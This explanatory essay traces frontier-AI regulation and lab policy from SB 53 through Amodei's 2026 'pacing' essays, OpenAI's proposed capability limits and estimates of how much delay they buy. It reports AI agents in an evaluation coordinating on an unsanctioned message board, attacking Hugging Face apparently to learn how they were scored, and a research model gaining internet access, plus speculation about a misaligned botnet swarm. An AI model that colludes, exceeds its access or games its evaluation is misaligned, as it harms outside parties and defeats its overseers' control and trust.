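The law covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects whistleblowers.

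| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

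A lab could publish an alarming risk assessment under SB 53 and release the model the same day. The provision that comes closest to slowing a release lets the attorney general seek fines from a large developer that breaks its own framework. This gives some legal force to a promise in the framework not to release a model before certain safeguards are ready. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, and a $1 million fine is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. Because companies can be fined for breaking their promises, they also have a reason to promise less.

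Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It repeated that it preferred a federal law, but said AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on one. It also noted that the leading labs already published much of what the bill required. The bill therefore required little new of Anthropic, though it would stop the company and its rivals from quietly ending that disclosure.

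OpenAI had taken a different position in August, when Lehane wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a lab as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had signed both. Lehane also warned about the burden on start-ups, but SB 53's main duties did not apply to companies that small. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, publicly called the letter misleading. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmonising state and federal rules.

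Meta did not back the bill while it was pending but called it a positive step afterwards. Google did not endorse it either, and its clearest position on such laws was still that federal law should override them, as it had written in its White House submission.

### Money for and against

People and companies linked to the labs also spent money to influence who would write the next laws. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light federal regulation over state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its founding backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The committee's early targets included Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's counterpart to SB 53. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations are weak evidence of Altman's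 views. Meta put about $65 million of company money into several committees for state elections.

Anthropic backed the other side in February 2026, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, helped found it.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Twelve days after announcing that donation, Anthropic loosened its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. At the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025, Amodei had said that other companies had followed Anthropic's example and that, "fingers crossed", its commitments had "held up pretty well".

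The version of 24 February 2026 removed the unilateral commitment. Anthropic would now consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap for its safety work, and separately set out what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead.

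Hassabis had made much the same argument against the 2023 pause letter. Anthropic made its promise that year even though the argument was already familiar. The promise would matter only when it became hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it as that point approached. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei has spoken of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which he said Anthropic's own safety work makes harder to bear.

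Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warned that danger can build up gradually and never set off an alarm if there are no fixed points at which a lab has to stop. He also took the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing the risks were not keeping up with the models.

If no lab will stop alone, only a rule that binds all of them can stop any of them. Amodei asked for such a rule four months later.

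### Amodei asks for a power to block models

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for compulsory testing of every model above a compute threshold. A qualified third party would assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the model's release. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to protect their model weights from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

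He said he had not asked for this earlier because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real hazards. Anthropic had seen this with its own voluntary policy, where he thought unimportant requirements could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort. He saw transparency laws as a way to collect evidence in the meantime. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, then convinced him that frontier models could now threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He thought biological risks might soon follow.

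This was a quick change. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still stressed that Anthropic had "cautiously advocated for a judicious and evidence-based approach", as quoted by Lawfare.

His account is only partly convincing. Legislators had identified two of his four risks well before Mythos, since SB 1047 listed cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological weapons as critical harms in 2024. Amodei had also told Newsom that year to expect serious misuse within one to three years. His case is stronger on testing, which was immature in 2024, because regulators need good tests to decide which models to block.

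Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, whose certification of aircraft is a form of licensing, but his essay asks only for compulsory tests and a blocking power. This is somewhat weaker than the licensing Altman endorsed in 2023 and much stronger than anything either man supported in 2025.

A power like this could also let a government punish companies it dislikes. Anthropic had experienced that danger a few months earlier, when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Amodei would limit the power to the four risks and have officials decide in light of the third party's assessment. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but does not specify them in the essay. Deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal to a court would be obvious candidates.

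The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". The charge is stronger here than it was against his transparency standard, because a power to block models can keep a rival's model off the market. But it can also keep Anthropic's off the market, and a lab at the frontier would be among the first to face the tests. The New Republic, by contrast, wanted stringent regulation of both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it also dismissed the "religious bromides" that Amodei and Altman use to describe their companies.

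Amodei did not ask for a pause. He wrote that the most powerful systems might one day, "perhaps relatively soon", be more like nuclear materials than aeroplanes and need tougher rules, but he did not want to get ahead of the evidence. The blocking power he proposed applies to release and deployment, and his essay does not propose a power to stop training. That leaves a gap in two of the risk areas he identified, because a lab can lose control of a model it has never released and can use that model to automate research on the next one.

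## Calls to slow the frontier, and who refused, July to December 2026

Hassabis's main reasons for not signing the 2023 pause letter were that not everyone would take part and that nobody could check compliance. A better proposal could address both, and in the second half of 2026 other lab leaders began to make proposals on roughly those terms.

In July, Hassabis called for a standards body for frontier AI, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*. It would write assessment protocols and test models in areas that matter to national security, according to Huamani (2026) in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. He thought the industry would probably have to fund the body, because it would need excellent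 technical staff and a lot of computing power.

Industry funding would ease Blumenthal's worry that a regulator would lack scientists, but it would worsen Hawley's worry about industry control, because the labs would be paying their own examiners. The stockbrokers' regulator can also fine firms and expel them from the business. An AI body would need similar powers before its tests could delay a model.

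### What changed Amodei's mind

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) endorsed pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

The first was speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building their successors. This is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form it would need no human involvement. He feared that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

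The second was a break-in in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated, and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that Anthropic had had similar though less severe incidents, and that every lab should act as if OpenAI's had been its own.

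The break-in is good evidence that current agents can coordinate against their developers' wishes, but the botnet timetable is Amodei's guess. His June proposal did not cover training, and the episode exposed that gap because the agents did their damage during a test.

### OpenAI's policy post and Amodei's three steps

OpenAI had set out its position a few days before Amodei. In a long policy post, Lehane wrote that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements and would keep supporting state laws that strengthen AI safety. Huamani reported that Lehane listed common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI would also push for international agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop". Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had offered the White House voluntary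 testing in return for relief from state rules.

Amodei's plan had three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, a permanent place in the company. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
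2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, and Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators also matter to the other two steps, because a promise to slow down does little if rivals cannot check it.

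The second step needs government help because some forms of coordination are, in Amodei's words, "legally challenging". Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. For the third step, he ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said an AI slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than those treaties.

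### Why now and not in 2023

Amodei still thought the 2023 pause letter had made little sense, because nobody could have said how to use the extra time. He argued that the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and believed that even an extra year or two used for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

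Altman had made much the same complaint to the Senate in 2023. It is fair about research, but less fair about the letter's request for shared safety protocols and outside audits, since neither required models that misbehave. If labs had agreed on them in 2023, they would have had common standards to build on when their agents started to misbehave.

Amodei wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. The plan could therefore provide an extra year or two only if the American lead is at least that long, or if China slows down too. For this reason, he also wanted to keep American export controls in place.

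### How much the other leaders endorsed

Three of them responded within nine hours, according to the timeline in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Musk was the first to respond, quoting the essay on X and writing "Dario is right". Berkowitz called this a shock because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the 2023 letter. His post did not set out a policy, and his other views fit the plan poorly. In an interview with *The Economist* that summer, he had doubted that government officials could tell whether a model was fit for release. He preferred to give competitors a week or two to examine each new model, since they have the skill to find problems and a motive to report them. Competitors would also have a reason to exaggerate what they found.

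Altman went furthest, agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier". He meant that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures have significant costs. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed a federal framework but told his followers that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. In May 2025 he had told the Senate that he did not want to be slowed down.

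Hassabis wrote that the essay's direction was correct but "the details need working through". He no longer ran Google DeepMind day to day, so even a stronger endorsement would not have bound the lab.

### Zuckerberg's refusal

Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown a few days later. He wrote on X that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely and can set its own pace. He argued that labs can be trusted to do this because customers will not want agents that ignore their instructions (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*) and because companies face "significant liability" for harm.

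Zuckerberg also said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He urged labs to commit most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. Ten days later he was still resisting an industrywide slowdown, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, agreed with him and said that market forces made new laws unnecessary.

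Pressure from customers works for faults that customers notice. It would not have protected Hugging Face, because no customer was involved when the agents attacked its systems. Liability covers harm to outsiders, but only up to what the company can pay. Neither incentive solves the competitive problem, because a lab that moves at a safe pace will lose ground to labs that do not. Zuckerberg's own example was about a product release, and delaying a release reduces sales but does not have to slow research.

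Zuckerberg's suggestion about computing power is more interesting because it addresses the activity that worried Amodei. Some of Amodei's critics want the law to cap the computing power that labs use for AI research. Zuckerberg offered a voluntary version, and was no more specific than saying that a "significant majority" of computing power should go to users.

### The White House accord and OpenAI's pauses

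On 29 September the White House issued a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as advocating industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators. The Accord did not change the argument for legislation, because it lacks the legal penalties that would make labs dependably take those steps. That month the White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

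By then OpenAI had twice paused some of its own work. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It was close to the kind of stop that Altman had told the Senate to expect in 2023. But OpenAI paused in September because containment had failed, so the pause does not show that it would slow down when nothing had gone wrong.

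### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

In the second essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test the models. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases, which closes the gap in Amodei's June proposal. He would require a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supported the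 power to block but expected officials to face contested judgement calls under any process, because the science of risk assessment is still poor.

The speed limit is the newest idea. A lab that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei described AI's role in AI research as a spectrum, from writing code that filters data to building a successor with no human intervention, and he uses the waiting period to draw a line between the two. Each new model helps build the next, so the delay would recur with every generation.

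Amodei also changed his position on state laws. In 2025 he had accepted that a national transparency standard could supersede them. He now wanted any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He also wrote that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. OpenAI had asked for such protection in March 2025. Amodei also rejected the view that liability is enough on its own, a view close to the one Zuckerberg had argued.

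Anthropic took two voluntary steps. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research on improving future models. Safety research could continue during the wait. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident had prompted the delay.

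### Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and loosen those limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Their reasoning differed from Amodei's in that they argued even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

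Staying under a limit requires a way to measure capability, and OpenAI's main candidate is perplexity. During pretraining a model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen, and lower is better. If the model gives the correct tokens p₁ to pₙ probabilities P(p₁) to P(pₙ), each based on the text before it, then

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × [log P(p₁) + … + log P(pₙ)]

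Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as the measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and published scores for the company's models. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's internal code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

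A perplexity limit is attractive because one number tracks general progress in pretraining, whereas developers can train a model to do well on a particular test. But Pachocki acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between labs and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Outsiders also cannot check scores on private code. A model could stay within the limit and still become much more dangerous through better reasoning or tools, so other tests would be needed too, and OpenAI proposes using some.

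The larger omissions are political. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They said only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Faisal found no mention of government involvement either, although in September Altman had asked the UN Security Council for countries to adopt shared standards. In 2023 Altman had endorsed an agency that could take away his company's licence, but his 2026 proposal, which concerns a far more powerful technology, names nobody who could enforce it.

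### How much time would the proposals buy?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated this with a model of how AI speeds up its own research. Lifland reported these median delays:

| Measure | Assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
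| 14-day wait | Stays in place throughout the period of rapid self-improvement | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The medians come from wide distributions, and Lifland thought the last figure was slightly too low. The first assumption is generous, since Amodei would apply the wait only to significantly more capable models. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They used the same project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They explain that the effect is small because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

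All these figures fall well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the lower speed from 50 to 85.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He was measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its rivals, while Lifland's 2 to 3 days is how much later dangerous AI arrives, so the two figures are compatible. A lab can therefore make a real sacrifice and barely delay dangerous AI, which is a good argument for rules that bind all the labs.

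### Capture, China and the charge of racing

David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded to the September endorsements by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or perhaps an election-season stunt. Berkowitz also saw a political motive. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and senators such as Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause, so the labs may have been trying to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

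Anthropic has since done part of what it was dared to do, through its evaluators, 14-day wait and training delay. The capture argument rests on fixed costs that large firms bear more easily, so it still has some force against compulsory audits and evaluators but much less against the waiting period. A wait most disadvantages the lab with the most capable new model, because its rivals can catch up in the meantime. OpenAI's shared limits are more ambiguous, because a ceiling lets followers catch up with the leaders but also stops them from overtaking.

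Sacks and others in Silicon Valley also argued that a slowdown would help China. Altman replied that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Amodei answered that going from extremely fast to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and that the United States can hold China back by other means. In November he backed three bills to do that. Lifland thought the plan did not go far enough. He thought that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China. If he is right about how long it would take, Amodei's third step matters much more than the first two, but Amodei developed it least in November.

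The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement that Amodei signed, published a statement on 18 November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Some were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so signing implied agreement about Anthropic's conduct but not about a remedy.

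Amodei's defence in the second essay is what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a lab that adopts good practices attracts staff and customers, pushing its rivals to copy those practices. He admitted that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field, but said it still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz argued from this that if Anthropic can raise standards from second place, it does not need to be first, and its lead mainly speeds up everyone else. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, a judgment that has rested with the company itself since February.
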